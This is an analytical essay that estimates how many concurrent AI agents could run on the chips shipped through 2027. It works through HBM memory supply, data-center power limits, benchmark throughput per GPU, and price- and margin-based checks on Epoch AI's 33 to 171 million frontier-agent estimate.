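The four designers' share of HBM supply also rose partly because US export controls cut off Chinese buyers. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the designers did not use about 38% of HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before the controls took effect. The designers can't repeat that gain in share, so their supply now has to grow with production.

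Packaging capacity is a less dependable basis for a limit because TSMC has expanded it quickly, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but the constraint eased during 2025 as the new capacity opened. Epoch's later analysis puts the four designers' share at 80–85%.

The memory limit is firmer, but memory makers can raise it by shifting some production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which makes DRAM even scarcer.

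HBM supply is also a useful limit because it caps how many agents' caches future chips can hold.

### Converting memory into chips

Memory makers usually measure output in bits. A byte is eight bits, and a GB300 carries 288 GB of HBM, so the conversion is

**GB300-equivalents = gigabits of HBM ÷ 8 ÷ 288**

A billion gigabits is 125 million gigabytes, enough for about 434,000 GB300s.

Gigabits (Gb) and gigabytes (GB) are easy to confuse, and an article that reports a company's plan in gigabytes instead of gigabits overstates it by a factor of eight. Prices can help catch this error. Epoch AI puts the cost of HBM at $10 to $20 per gigabyte. A plan for 16 billion gigabits is 2 billion gigabytes, worth $20–40 billion and enough for about 7 million GB300-equivalents. If the 16 billion were gigabytes, the memory would be worth $160–320 billion. Micron estimates that the entire HBM market was $35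 billion in 2025, so a single company's plan on that scale would almost certainly be a unit error.

At the same prices of $10 to $20 per gigabyte, $35 billion buys 1.75 to 3.5 billion gigabytes, which gives a rough 2025 total of 6 to 12 million GB300-equivalents.

Chip sales provide another way to check this. The H100 has 80 GB of memory, and the H200 has 141 GB with about the same computing power. If the 13.3 million H100-equivalents sold in 2025 averaged between 80 and 141 GB each, they had 1.1 to 1.9 billion GB in total, equal in memory to about 4 to 6.5 million GB300-equivalents.

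The two ranges barely overlap, at a little over 6 million. The gap may exist partly because some of the memory sold in 2025 was still in warehouses or half-finished chips at year-end. Some also went to chip designers that Epoch's sales data leave out, and the average price may have been near the top of its range. An estimate of 6 to 8 million GB300-equivalents for 2025 seems reasonable.

For 2026 and 2027, the result depends on how fast the makers can increase output. In one case in the next table, output doubles each year, which is close to the growth in the market's dollar value in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion. The other case assumes slower growth of 50% a year because new production lines take longer to open.

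| Growth in HBM output | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 9–12 million GB300-equivalents (21–28 billion gigabits) | 14–18 million (31–41 billion gigabits) |
| Doubling each year | 12–16 million (28–37 billion gigabits) | 24–32 million (55–74 billion gigabits) |

These calculations are conditional, and the totals are in gigabits so that readers can compare them with the makers' combined production plans. Forecasts of the market's dollar value need more care because prices tend to rise in a shortage. If the market's value doubles while the price per gigabyte rises by 20%, output grows by only 67%.

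For chip sales to stay on trend, HBM supply would have to grow about as fast as in the doubling case. In 8-bit arithmetic, a GB300 equals about 2.5 H100s, so the 33 million H100-equivalents projected for 2026 have the computing power of about 13 million GB300s. If they also had as much memory as that many GB300s, they would use 13 million GB300-equivalents of HBM, roughly twice the amount for 2025. Another 2.5-fold increase in 2027 would require 33 million GB300-equivalents of HBM, slightly more than the doubling case provides.

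Designers could get more computing power from the same HBM supply by using less memory per unit of computing power, but they have not been doing so. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth shipped with AI chips has grown 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, faster than the chips' total computing power. If HBM output only doubles each year, sales of computing power will probably have to grow more slowly than they have since 2024.

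### Chips that are sold but not running

The delay between sale and use reduces C more than any other correction. Epoch estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were working at the end of 2025 if the delay is one quarter, and 12 million if it is two. The effect is large because, when sales rise 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in the latest quarter make up about a fifth of all chips ever sold.

The length of the delay is uncertain. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had fallen to weeks. But Nvidia can record a sale when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer, well before they reach a data center. Chips also sit unused when a data center lacks the power to run them.

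### Retirement of old chips

Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its total. AI chips probably last three to six years, so some of the older ones must already be gone. This matters little for now, because all the chips sold in 2022 and 2023 make up about 8% of the total at the end of 2025 and about 3% of the total projected for the end of 2026.

Chip retirement would matter more if growth slowed. When the cumulative total grows by a factor g each year, chips more than L years old make up 1/g^L of it. With 2.5-fold annual growth, chips over four years old are less than 3% of the total. With 50% annual growth they are 20%, so a count that ignored retirement would be much too high if most of them had stopped working. Operators short of electricity may also switch off old chips early, since newer ones do more work for the same power.

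### More memory in each chip

Memory per chip has risen from 80 GB in the H100 to 288 GB in the GB300. If the next generation had 576 GB, a billion gigabytes of HBM would be enough for 1.7 million chips instead of 3.5 million. A forecast would count the memory twice if it assumed 288 GB per chip to calculate the number of chips, then assigned every chip the capacity of the newer model.

Counting in GB300-equivalents avoids this, because a chip with 576 GB counts as two. If memory limits the number of agents, the larger chip holds twice as many. If bandwidth is the limit, the same amount of HBM could serve more or fewer agents, depending on whether the new memory is also faster.

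### New factories after 2027

Memory factories take years to build, so output through 2027 depends largely on plants that already exist or are under construction. After that, the investments customers are now offering to finance could add a great deal of capacity. The packaging shortage shows how fast a bottleneck can ease once a manufacturer has expanded.

The supply of logic dies may then limit production more than HBM does. Rubin chips use TSMC's newer 3-nanometer process, and Epoch AI expects AI chips to take a growing share of advanced production. An estimate for 2028 or later based only on HBM could therefore be too low if memory makers expand quickly, or too high if TSMC can't supply enough logic dies.

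### Hardware outside the count

Epoch's component data leave out the chips that Meta, Microsoft and Tesla design for themselves. An estimate based on total HBM production includes the memory in those chips but leaves out any chip that doesn't use HBM. Epoch's Nvidia count also omits the L40, a lower-grade data-center GPU. One analyst forecast $2–3 billion of L40 sales for 2023, compared with Nvidia's computing revenue of about $39 billion in the fiscal year covering most of 2023.

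Leaving out gaming GPUs, personal computers and phones matters more if the limit is meant to cover all agents. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that Jaiswal and colleagues tested would take up about 15 GB if its parameters were stored in 4 bits each, and a cache for 50,000 tokens adds about 5 GB. One such agent would fit on a gaming GPU with 24 GB of memory or on a well-equipped laptop, but a typical phone would need a much smaller model.

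These devices are numerous, but each can hold only one or a few agents. If, for illustration, owners left 50 million suitable computers on, those computers could run about 50 million small agents. At the 56 agents per chip in the earlier example, about 900,000 GB300s could hold the same number of sessions of a trillion-parameter model. That model is far too big for a home computer, so hardware outside data centers increases the number of small agents but adds almost none that run frontier models.

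## How many chips data centers can power

A chip counts toward C only once a data center can house, cool and power it. Data center capacity therefore sets a second limit, which can be higher or lower than the limit set by chip production.

### From a gigawatt to chips

Developers usually describe large data centers by their power in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Seattle draws about 1.7 GW at its peak, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

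Less than half of a site's power reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI broke down the rest for a data center full of Nvidia GB200s at peak load. For every watt the computing equipment uses, the site needs another 0.4 watts for cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Network switches and management machines add 14% to the power of the servers, and the CPUs, storage and wiring inside the servers add 53% to the power of the GPUs. Multiplying 1.4 × 1.14 × 1.53 gives 2.44, so the site must draw 2,440 watts for each GPU that uses 1,000 watts.

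Counting in racks is easier because a rack's rated power already includes its CPUs and internal wiring. *Energy Is All You Need* lists a maximum of about 120 kilowatts for a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power entering the site | | 1,000 MW |
| Left after cooling and losses | ÷ 1.4 | 714 MW |
| Left for servers | ÷ 1.14 | 627 MW |
| Racks | ÷ 0.12 MW | 5,220 |
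| GPUs | × 72 | 376,000 |

Google and Amazon lose less power to cooling. For such companies, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses about 1.2 instead of 1.4, which raises the result to 439,000 GPUs. GB300 racks need more power than GB200 racks. Assuming 140 kilowatts per GB300 rack, a gigawatt would power 322,000 GPUs. A round figure of 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt is close enough for the calculations below.

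Some published capacities cover only the computing equipment ("IT power") and leave out cooling. A gigawatt of IT power can run about 526,000 GB200s, and confusing it with the power of the whole facility changes the count by 40%.

### From chips to agents

Nvidia reports AA-AgentPerf results of 57.5 agents per GB300 at 30 tokens a second, a speed that is not among the benchmark's launch targets. At 57.5 agents per GPU, 350,000 GPUs would serve about 20 million agents, each using about 50 watts of the site's power.

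Nvidia's figure of 61,400 agents per megawatt equals 61 million per gigawatt, counting only GPU and memory power, as Artificial Analysis does. Dividing by 2.44 to include all other power use lowers this to 25 million.

The remaining gap between 20 and 25 million comes from the difference between measured and rated power. The GPUs in the benchmark drew about 940 watts each, while a site with 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt reserves about 1,170 watts for each. The reserve covers sudden swings in load. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports that the load of AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. An operator with batteries to absorb the swings might safely install more chips.

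Both results depend on the benchmark's fairly short contexts. With 100,000 tokens of context and about 16 agents per GPU, a gigawatt would serve about 6 million agents.

The age of the chips matters even more. Nvidia's figure for the H200 is 2,600 agents per megawatt, so with the same overhead, a gigawatt serves only 1.1 million agents. An operator who can't get more power could replace H200s with GB300s and serve more than 20 times as many agents through the same grid connection. Power thus limits the number of chips more firmly than the number of agents, although the operator would still have to obtain the replacement chips.

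### AI data-center power now and by 2030

Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold through 2025 at full load would take about 30 GW. It multiplies each chip's rated power by 2.5 to account for the rest of the data center. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported over 10 GW, based on the same sales database. That figure probably covers only the chips, since 30 GW divided by 2.5 is 12 GW.

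The IEA counts all data centers, including the many that store files and run websites. In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, it put their total capacity at 120 GW and expected another 120 GW by 2030, as Tom's Hardware reported in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. AI would take 75% of the addition, or 90 GW. The IEA also used satellite images to track 93 purpose-built AI sites, whose capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and should reach about 50 GW when complete. The 17 GW is below Epoch AI's 30 GW at least partly because many AI chips are in other data centers.

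Ostrovsky projects steeper growth. If current trends continue, AI data centers in the United States alone could need 100 GW by 2030, compared with the average of 120 GW that all US industry used in 2025.

Many forecasts give energy in terawatt-hours (TWh) instead of capacity in gigawatts. Capacity is the most power a site can draw, while energy is what it uses over a period. One gigawatt drawn continuously for a year is 8.76 TWh. The IEA put the consumption of all data centers at 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW. That is less than half of the 120 GW of capacity it reported a year later. Growth during that year explains a little of the difference. Data centers also fill up with servers gradually, and their owners often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first.

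Estimating the number of chips directly from annual energy use would give far too low a figure. The IEA's April 2026 projection of 950 TWh for 2030 equals an average of 108 GW, but capacity would be about 240 GW if the November forecast is right.

The research firm Gartner expects AI servers to use 258 TWh in 2027, more than conventional servers for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware. That is an average of 29 GW, not counting cooling.

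### Do chips or power run out first?

In spring 2026 Ivan Chiam of SemiAnalysis said there were not enough chips to fill the data centers then being built. Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*, which reports his view, adds that the price of renting an H100 had risen by about 30% since November. The increase is weak evidence for his view, because a rented H100 is already installed and powered, so a shortage of either chips or power would raise rents.

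The five largest cloud companies had tripled their combined capital spending since 2024, while the companies that make chips, servers and cooling equipment had raised theirs by only half. TSMC's most advanced factories were running at full capacity, and a new factory takes two to three years to build.

MUFG's *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), a May note from the Japanese bank, called energy a more binding constraint than chips. Tom's Hardware drew the same conclusion from the IEA's November report. But the IEA itself lists advanced packaging and memory chips as bottlenecks alongside power equipment, in a passage quoted in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

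Ostrovsky thinks US power supply will probably keep up, because electricity costs little compared with the chips it runs. A company that can afford the chips can also afford an expensive power source. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days.

Some developers may be unable to copy xAI. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA reports that supply is tight. It also calculates that, for reliable power, a site without a grid connection needs generating capacity 30% to 70% above its demand. The agency expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 GW of data centers by 2030, enough for roughly 5 to 9 million GB300s.

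Existing US grids could also supply another 76 GW if data centers partly shut down at peak hours, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, according to an estimate Ostrovsky cites. He adds that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

The previous section's growth cases for HBM output allow a rough test of the two positions. At 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt, the chips made with that memory would need the following amounts of new power.

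| Growth in HBM output | Chips made in 2026 | Chips made in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 26–34 GW | 40–51 GW |
| Doubling each year | 34–46 GW | 69–91 GW |

The IEA expects AI to add 90 GW by 2030, an average of a little over 22 GW a year. Even with the slower growth in memory, the chips made in 2027 would need about twice that. If the IEA's power forecast is right and memory makers expand as assumed, chipmakers will soon produce more chips than data centers can power.

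However, the IEA lowered its forecast partly because it expects chips to be scarce, so the forecast doesn't show how much power the industry could build. With more chips available, developers would have reason to build faster. The table also applies the GB300's ratio of memory to power to all chips. Chiam's account fits early 2026 well, when memory was sold out and buildings lacked hardware. Power looks more likely to be the limit from 2027 on, especially if HBM output doubles each year, but the evidence doesn't show when the change will come.

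Whether power or chips are the limit also varies by location. The IEA found that planned data centers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than local grids can supply at peak. A developer there may have chips on order but no grid connection for them, while another may have finished a building and still lack the chips to fill it.

### Plans, delays and cancellations

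Announced capacity is a poor guide to future capacity. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 projects of over 100 megawatts each. The institute, which studies data centers, expects developers to build half of these projects and half of the built ones to reach their planned power, so it expects only 25% of the total planned power to become available.

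A data center project's operating capacity can be far below its planned capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, OpenAI's Stargate project should exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was operating in April 2026. Six more US sites were under construction, so the gap reflects the project's early stage more than failure.

Grid connections are often the slowest part. Renewable power plants take one to five years to complete, and TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that transmission lines can take three to five times as long. Local opposition and lawsuits also blocked or delayed $156 billion worth of US projects in 2025, by one count that the Hindustan Times cites. In April 2026 Maine's legislature voted to ban new data centers above 20 megawatts until November 2027. The governor vetoed the bill, but lawmakers in more than ten other states were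 considering similar measures.

A halt to new approvals would have little immediate effect on the number of chips running. Even the fastest large sites take many months to build, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the time from empty land to operation at under two years, so most large sites due to open in 2027 must already be under construction. A halt in late 2026 would mainly reduce capacity opening in 2028 or later, unless it also stopped finished sites from connecting to the grid.

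### Combining the two limits

The number of chips in service at any date is the smaller of two running totals:

**chips in service = min(chips shipped so far, chips that powered data centers can hold)**

Comparing only each year's additions gives the wrong answer, because spare space and uninstalled chips carry over to the next year. The table shows this with invented numbers, in millions of chips.

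| Year | Shipped that year | New powered space | Total shipped | Total space | In service | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 30 | 24 | 24 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 54 | 50 | 0 |

Power is the limit only in year 2, when it leaves 6 million chips idle. These chips start running in year 3, once new sites open. Adding up the smaller of each year's two additions would give 10 + 12 + 20 = 42 million chips in service by year 3, which is 8 million too few.

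A construction delay should therefore only postpone when chips enter service. If every new site opened six months late while the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, the number in service at any time would be 1/√2.6, or 62%, of what it would have been without the delay. A delay at a single site has a smaller effect, because the owner can send the chips to another site that has room.

A one-gigawatt site full of GB300s that opens a year late still loses up to 175 billion agent-hours, assuming 20 million agents running 8,760 hours each. A long delay can also use up part of a chip's useful life, since newer chips may make it uneconomical to run before it wears out.

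Epoch AI's estimate of the chips running at the end of 2025 already allows three to six months between sale and use, which includes some of the wait for power. To avoid counting the same delay twice, an analyst should lower the count further only for delays beyond those months.

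## An estimate for the chips shipped through 2027

Jason Li of Epoch AI combined the supply of chips with the number of agents per chip in *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, which Epoch published on October 2, 2026. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page gives his main result as 33 to 171 million concurrent agents running frontier models, the most capable available. The same chips could support about 1.9 billion agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both figures are upper limits on what the hardware could support, because they assume that all the chips run agents around the clock.

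The DeepSeek figure is 11 to 58 times the frontier figure. Part of that gap comes from differences between the models, but Li also had to count agents per chip in two ways, and the methods have different weaknesses.

### From memory to GPUs

Li started from HBM supply because it limits how many AI chips the industry can make. He took projected HBM shipments for 2025 through 2027 and calculated how many GB300s that memory could equip, according to Li and Bye's article summarizing the report. The total excludes chips sold before 2025.

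If Li used Nvidia's figure of 57.5 agents per GB300, the result of 1.9 billion agents for DeepSeek V4 Pro implies 33 million GB300-equivalents, or about 76 billion gigabits of HBM. That fits the memory makers' likely output. In the HBM growth cases worked out earlier, output over the three years is enough for 29–38 million GB300-equivalents if it grows by 50% a year, and 42–56 million if it doubles each year.

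A benchmark setting of 20 tokens a second would fit less well. Callahan's secondhand figures imply about 86 agents per GPU at that speed, so 1.9 billion agents would need only 22 million GPUs, fewer than even the slow-growth case provides. The calculations below therefore use 33 million GPUs, though Li's count may differ somewhat.

This estimate is fairly cautious. If sales of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold from 2025 through 2027 would match the peak computing power of about 52 million GB300s. A count of 33 million makes sense only if the memory shortage slows that growth.

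### Open-weight models: counting agents directly

DeepSeek publishes V4 Pro's parameters, so anyone with a rack of GPUs can run the model and measure how many agents each GPU can serve. Multiplying that figure by the total number of GPUs gives the upper bound, with no need to guess the model's size or the developer's profits.

This method's weakness is that the benchmark's workload may not resemble real use. Inputs in AA-AgentPerf average about 27,000 tokens. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis replayed on the same model, half the requests had more than 88,000 tokens of input and a tenth had more than 272,000. The earlier rough estimate of 16 agents per GPU at 100,000 tokens would reduce the 1.9 billion to about 530 million.

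That is probably too pessimistic, because the model uses sparse attention. At the 48 sessions per GPU in SemiAnalysis' test, 33 million GPUs would run 1.6 billion agents, though with no minimum speed. So the 1.9 billion figure could be too high by a factor of three or more for long coding sessions, even if the hardware count is right.

### Closed models: working backward from cost

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the size and memory needs of their best models secret, and outsiders can't run these models on their own hardware. But the companies publish their prices per token. If an analyst can work out from these prices what it costs the seller to serve one agent for an hour, dividing the hourly cost of running a GPU by that figure gives the number of agents sharing the GPU. For example, if a GPU costs $4 an hour and an agent costs $2 an hour to serve, each GPU must be serving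 two agents.

The calculation has three steps:

**price of an agent-hour = cached input × its price + new input × its price + output × its price**

**cost of an agent-hour = price of an agent-hour × (1 − seller's margin)**

**agents per GPU = cost of a GPU-hour ÷ cost of an agent-hour**

Sellers charge the least for cached input, which the model has already processed, and the most for output. Their margin is the share of the price left after they pay for the computing.

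### A worked example

Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that Li included in his comparison, cost $10 to $50 per million tokens in June 2026, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. Sellers usually quote the input price first, so the example uses $10 for new input and $50 for output. It assumes $1 for cached input because Anthropic has generally priced that at a tenth of normal input.

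Suppose each request has 88,000 tokens of input, the median in SemiAnalysis' sessions. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, in Tom's Hardware, cites a call-center consultancy's finding that 96% of the input to its Claude Code agents was old conversation. At that share, about 84,500 tokens are cached and 3,500 are new. The model writes 444 tokens in reply, which takes 15 seconds at 30 tokens a second. With a few more seconds for running tools and processing the input, the agent takes one step every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour.

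| Type of token | Per step | Per hour | Price per million | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 84,500 | 15.2 million | $1 | $15.20 |
| New input | 3,500 | 0.63 million | $10 | $6.30 |
| Output | 444 | 0.08 million | $50 | $4.00 |
| **Total** | | | | **$25.50** |

Output has the highest price per token but makes up the smallest share of the bill. Cached input makes up 60%, because the agent resends its whole history at every step.

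The total therefore depends heavily on how much of the input comes from the cache. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, finds that cached prompts make up more than 85% of agent tokens. If only 85% of the input in the example were cached, the agent-hour would cost $41 instead of $25.50. The example's higher share is probably closer for coding agents, since Quilici and colleagues also report cache hit rates above 95%. A speed of 60 tokens a second would also raise the total, to about $40, because the agent would fit more steps into the hour.

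The cost of a GPU-hour is another uncertain input. A $40,000 chip that runs for four years costs $1.14 an hour. Electricity for the chip and its share of the data center, at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, adds about 23 cents. The owner also pays for networking, the building, staff and financing, and a cloud company that rents the chip out adds a profit. The example assumes a total of $4 per GPU-hour. At $2, the calculation would give half as many agents.

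### How the margin changes the headcount

The next table applies different margins to the $25.50 agent-hour.

| Seller's margin | Cost of serving an agent-hour | Agents per GPU | Agents on 33 million GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $12.75 | 0.31 | 10 million |
| 70% | $7.65 | 0.52 | 17 million |
| 80% | $5.10 | 0.78 | 26 million |
| 90% | $2.55 | 1.57 | 52 million |
| 95% | $1.28 | 3.14 | 104 million |

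A higher assumed margin raises the estimated number of agents, because if more of the price is profit, each agent costs less to serve and more agents must fit on each GPU. An error of the same size matters much more at high margins. Raising the assumed margin from 50% to 55% adds 11% to the estimated number of agents, while raising it from 90% to 95% doubles it.

Li's results show an uncertainty of about this size. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes a chart of five models in which Claude Fable 5 alone ranges from 30 to 60 million agents, while DeepSeek V4 Pro has a single value. Uncertainty about the number of GPUs would have given both models a range, so Fable 5's twofold range probably comes from uncertainty about its cost, most likely about the margin. In the worked example, 33 to 60 million agents correspond to margins of 84% to 91%.

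Estimates for Anthropic allow a rough check on whether margins are that high. In Epoch AI's *Publications*, Josh You estimates the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Stewart's newsletter gives its annualized revenue as $65 billion. Much of the spending goes to training and research. If 44% went to inference, the share Epoch AI once assumed for OpenAI, serving customers would cost about $18 billion a year and the margin would be 73%.

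That margin is an average over everything Anthropic sells, and many customers pay less than the list price. Subscribers, for instance, pay a flat fee that can cover far more tokens than the fee would buy at list prices. If customers paid a third of the list price on average, an overall margin of 73% would mean a margin of 91% at list prices. The cost method starts from list prices, so it uses the margin at those prices, which could be 84% to 91% but is hard to confirm from outside the company.

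Prices are also business decisions, so they are a limited guide to hardware capacity. If Anthropic halved the price of Fable 5, its GPUs could still serve the same number of agents, but an analyst who estimated that number from the price and kept the same assumed profit margin would double the estimate.

### Comparing the two methods

With 33 million GPUs, Li's frontier range is one to five agents per GPU, compared with 57.5 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Frontier models may well be larger and need more memory for each agent, but differences in the assumed workload could also explain much of the gap. If the cost method used contexts of 88,000 tokens and a speed of 60 tokens a second, its agents would have over three times the context and twice the speed of those in Nvidia's benchmark. When reading the caches is the bottleneck, these two differences alone would reduce the number of agents per GPU by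 a factor of about 6.5. Differences between the models, along with any error in the margin, would then account for only the remaining factor of 2 to 9.

Applying the cost method to an open-weight model would be a useful test. At $4 per GPU-hour and 57.5 agents per GPU, serving DeepSeek V4 Pro costs about 7 cents per agent-hour. If several competing providers of the model charged far more than that for the benchmark's workload, either their margins would be surprisingly high or the benchmark would be too optimistic about ordinary operation.

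### Agents and full-time workers

An agent running nonstop counts as 4.2 full-time workers, so the frontier range equals about 140 to 720 million workers in Stewart's account, which Li and Bye round to 140 to 700 million. The DeepSeek agents equal about 8 billion workers.

Even the low end exceeds the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, the figure Li and Bye use for comparison. But this estimate assumes that every GPU runs agents. With 20% of the compute, frontier agents would supply as many hours as 28 to 144 million workers.

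### The revenue check

Li and Bye also estimated how much revenue this many agents would generate. They assumed that 20% of the compute, a share they call conservative, serves paying customers at current API prices, the per-token rates developers charge when other companies' software uses their models. This gives $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, their annualized revenue will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

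Stewart's newsletter puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion. At fivefold annual growth, their combined revenue would go from $105 billion to $1 trillion in about 17 months, so the end of 2027 is about right if the trend holds.

The revenue range also implies a price per agent-hour. More GPUs, a higher cost per GPU-hour or a higher margin would each raise both the number of agents and the revenue in the cost method. The low ends of the two ranges therefore correspond, as do the high ends.

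| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on all the chips | 33 million | 171 million |
| Agents on 20% of the chips | 6.6 million | 34.2 million |
| Agent-hours per year | 58 billion | 300 billion |
| Revenue per year | $2.6 trillion | $5.3 trillion |
| **Implied price per agent-hour** | **$45** | **$18** |

The $45 presumably applies to Claude Fable 5, which has the fewest agents in Li's comparison, and the $18 to a cheaper frontier model. Pairing the ends of the ranges the other way would give $92 and $9. The worked example came to $25.50, or about $40 with faster output or less caching, so $45 is a plausible price for a fast agent with a long context.

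At $45 an hour, a full-time year of 2,080 hours costs about $94,000. Customers would buy all the agent-hours the chips could supply only if an hour of an agent's work were worth roughly as much to them as an hour of a well-paid employee's. If agents used all the compute at today's prices, customers would have to spend $13 trillion to $26.5 trillion a year, far more than the market could absorb.

### What the revenue depends on

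Surprisingly, the revenue estimate doesn't depend on how much an agent-hour costs. A model that is twice as expensive to serve has half as many agents, each paying twice as much, so at the same margin it earns the same amount:

**revenue per GPU-hour = cost of a GPU-hour ÷ (1 − seller's margin)**

The check therefore tests the margin, the number of GPUs, their hourly cost and the share that serves customers, but it barely tests whether Li counted the tokens in an agent-hour correctly.

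Revenue of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year from 20% of 33 million GPUs works out to $45 to $92 per GPU-hour. The seller's margin would be 91% to 96% if a GPU-hour costs $4, and 82% to 91% if it costs $8. These margins are higher than the 73% estimated for Anthropic's whole business, which is a reason to be wary of multiplying future capacity by today's list prices.

### Why the two revenue figures disagree

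Discounts could explain a large part of the gap. If customers paid half the list price on average, the same agents would bring in $1.3 to $2.7 trillion. The number of agents would not change, as long as the analyst measured the margin against the list price.

Chips that ship in late 2027 will mostly start work in 2028. At fivefold annual growth, revenue would rise from $1 trillion to $2.2 trillion in six months, which, together with a 50% discount, would be enough to close the gap without leaving any chips idle. But developers would have to keep growing fivefold a year at a size no AI company has yet reached.

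Falling prices are an incomplete explanation. Stewart cites research by David Roodman and Luke Emberson, who found that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter. If developers cut prices because each GPU can serve more agents, revenue per GPU can stay the same, with twice as many agents at half the price each. Lower prices reduce the revenue from a given stock of GPUs only when they also reduce the margin. At $1 trillion a year in revenue, the same GPUs would earn about $17 an hour each, which is still a 77% margin at a cost of $4 an hour.

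Developers might also have more capacity than they can sell, a glut that Li and Bye consider possible. If prices stayed at their current level and revenue reached only $1 trillion, customers would use 38% of the available agent-hours if supply were at the low end of the range and 19% if it were at the high end. The remaining capacity could go to training or research, or sit idle.

The inputs could also be wrong. The gap would disappear if only 4% to 8% of the compute served paying customers at list prices. A lower margin would also close the gap, but it would reduce the number of agents the chips could run. If the $45 price were right and the margin were 77%, 33 million GPUs could run only about 13 million Fable 5 agents, well below Li's range. The revenue check gives some reason to suspect the frontier estimate is too high, but discounts and timing explain the mismatch at least as well.

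### In what sense it is an upper bound

Stewart calls nearly 2 billion agents the upper bound. It is one in the sense that Li assigned all the chips to agents and used a model that needs relatively little compute. But operators could fit more agents on the same chips by using a much smaller model, shorter contexts or slower replies. At 20 tokens a second, for example, the total would rise to about 2.8 billion, based on Callahan's figures.

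Leaving out the chips sold before 2025 makes little difference to the estimate. In November 2026, Li compared chips in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* using the Inference Performance Index, a calculation of how many agent requests each type of chip can handle at once. Each request has 262,000 tokens of cached context and about 1,000 new tokens, according to the Russian-language news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). By this measure, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200. Buyers had acquired about 6.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2024. Even if each of these matched an H200, they would add less than a million GB300-equivalents to the estimate, or about 2.5%.

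A larger problem is that Li's method treats all HBM as if it went into GB300s. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so it counts as about half a GB300, even though its capacity in the index is only an eighth of a GB300's. Some of the HBM shipped in 2025 went into H200s and other weaker chips, whose capacity the method overstates.

But the memory conversion undercounts newer chips. The index gives Nvidia's next model, the VR200, about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300. If the VR200 carries 288 GB of HBM, as Nvidia has announced, the conversion counts it as only one GB300. If a third of the 33 million GPUs were VR200s, the total capacity would be 40% higher than Li's method suggests. This undercount could easily outweigh the overcount of older chips, because most of the memory in the estimate ships in 2026 and 2027.

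The index is also calculated rather than measured. When Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half the calculated value. The 1.9 billion figure avoids this error if it is based on AA-AgentPerf, which measures working systems.

A shortage of power may delay the ceiling beyond 2027. At 350,000 GPUs per gigawatt, 33 million GPUs need about 94 GW, roughly three times what all the AI chips sold through 2025 would use at full load. Chips that shipped in 2025 account for about 20 GW of this. If AI data centers add a little over 22 GW a year, the average pace in the IEA's forecast, the remaining 74 GW would take until the spring of 2029. Developers may build faster than the IEA expects, but a forecast for the end of 2027 should not assume all of these GPUs will be running. Li and Bye likewise warn that data center construction could delay the hardware.

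The most consequential assumption is that models stay as they are today. If engineers cut the compute needed to serve Fable 5 to a tenth, ten times as many Fable 5 agents will fit on the same chips. If customers move to larger models that think longer, the number could fall below 33 million. Li's frontier range is an estimate for particular models with their 2026 compute needs, and the true number could be higher or lower. The DeepSeek figure is the safer choice for a limit that agent numbers are unlikely to exceed, provided that the agents need a model at least as large as DeepSeek's.

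## Why earlier and rival estimates differ so widely

Other estimates of how many agents or "digital workers" AI hardware could support range from about 100,000 to tens of billions. They differ mainly in whether they include one company's chips or the world's, and in what they count as one agent. Some count running copies of a model, while others count how many people's thinking or working hours those copies would match.

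### Reusing the chips that trained a model

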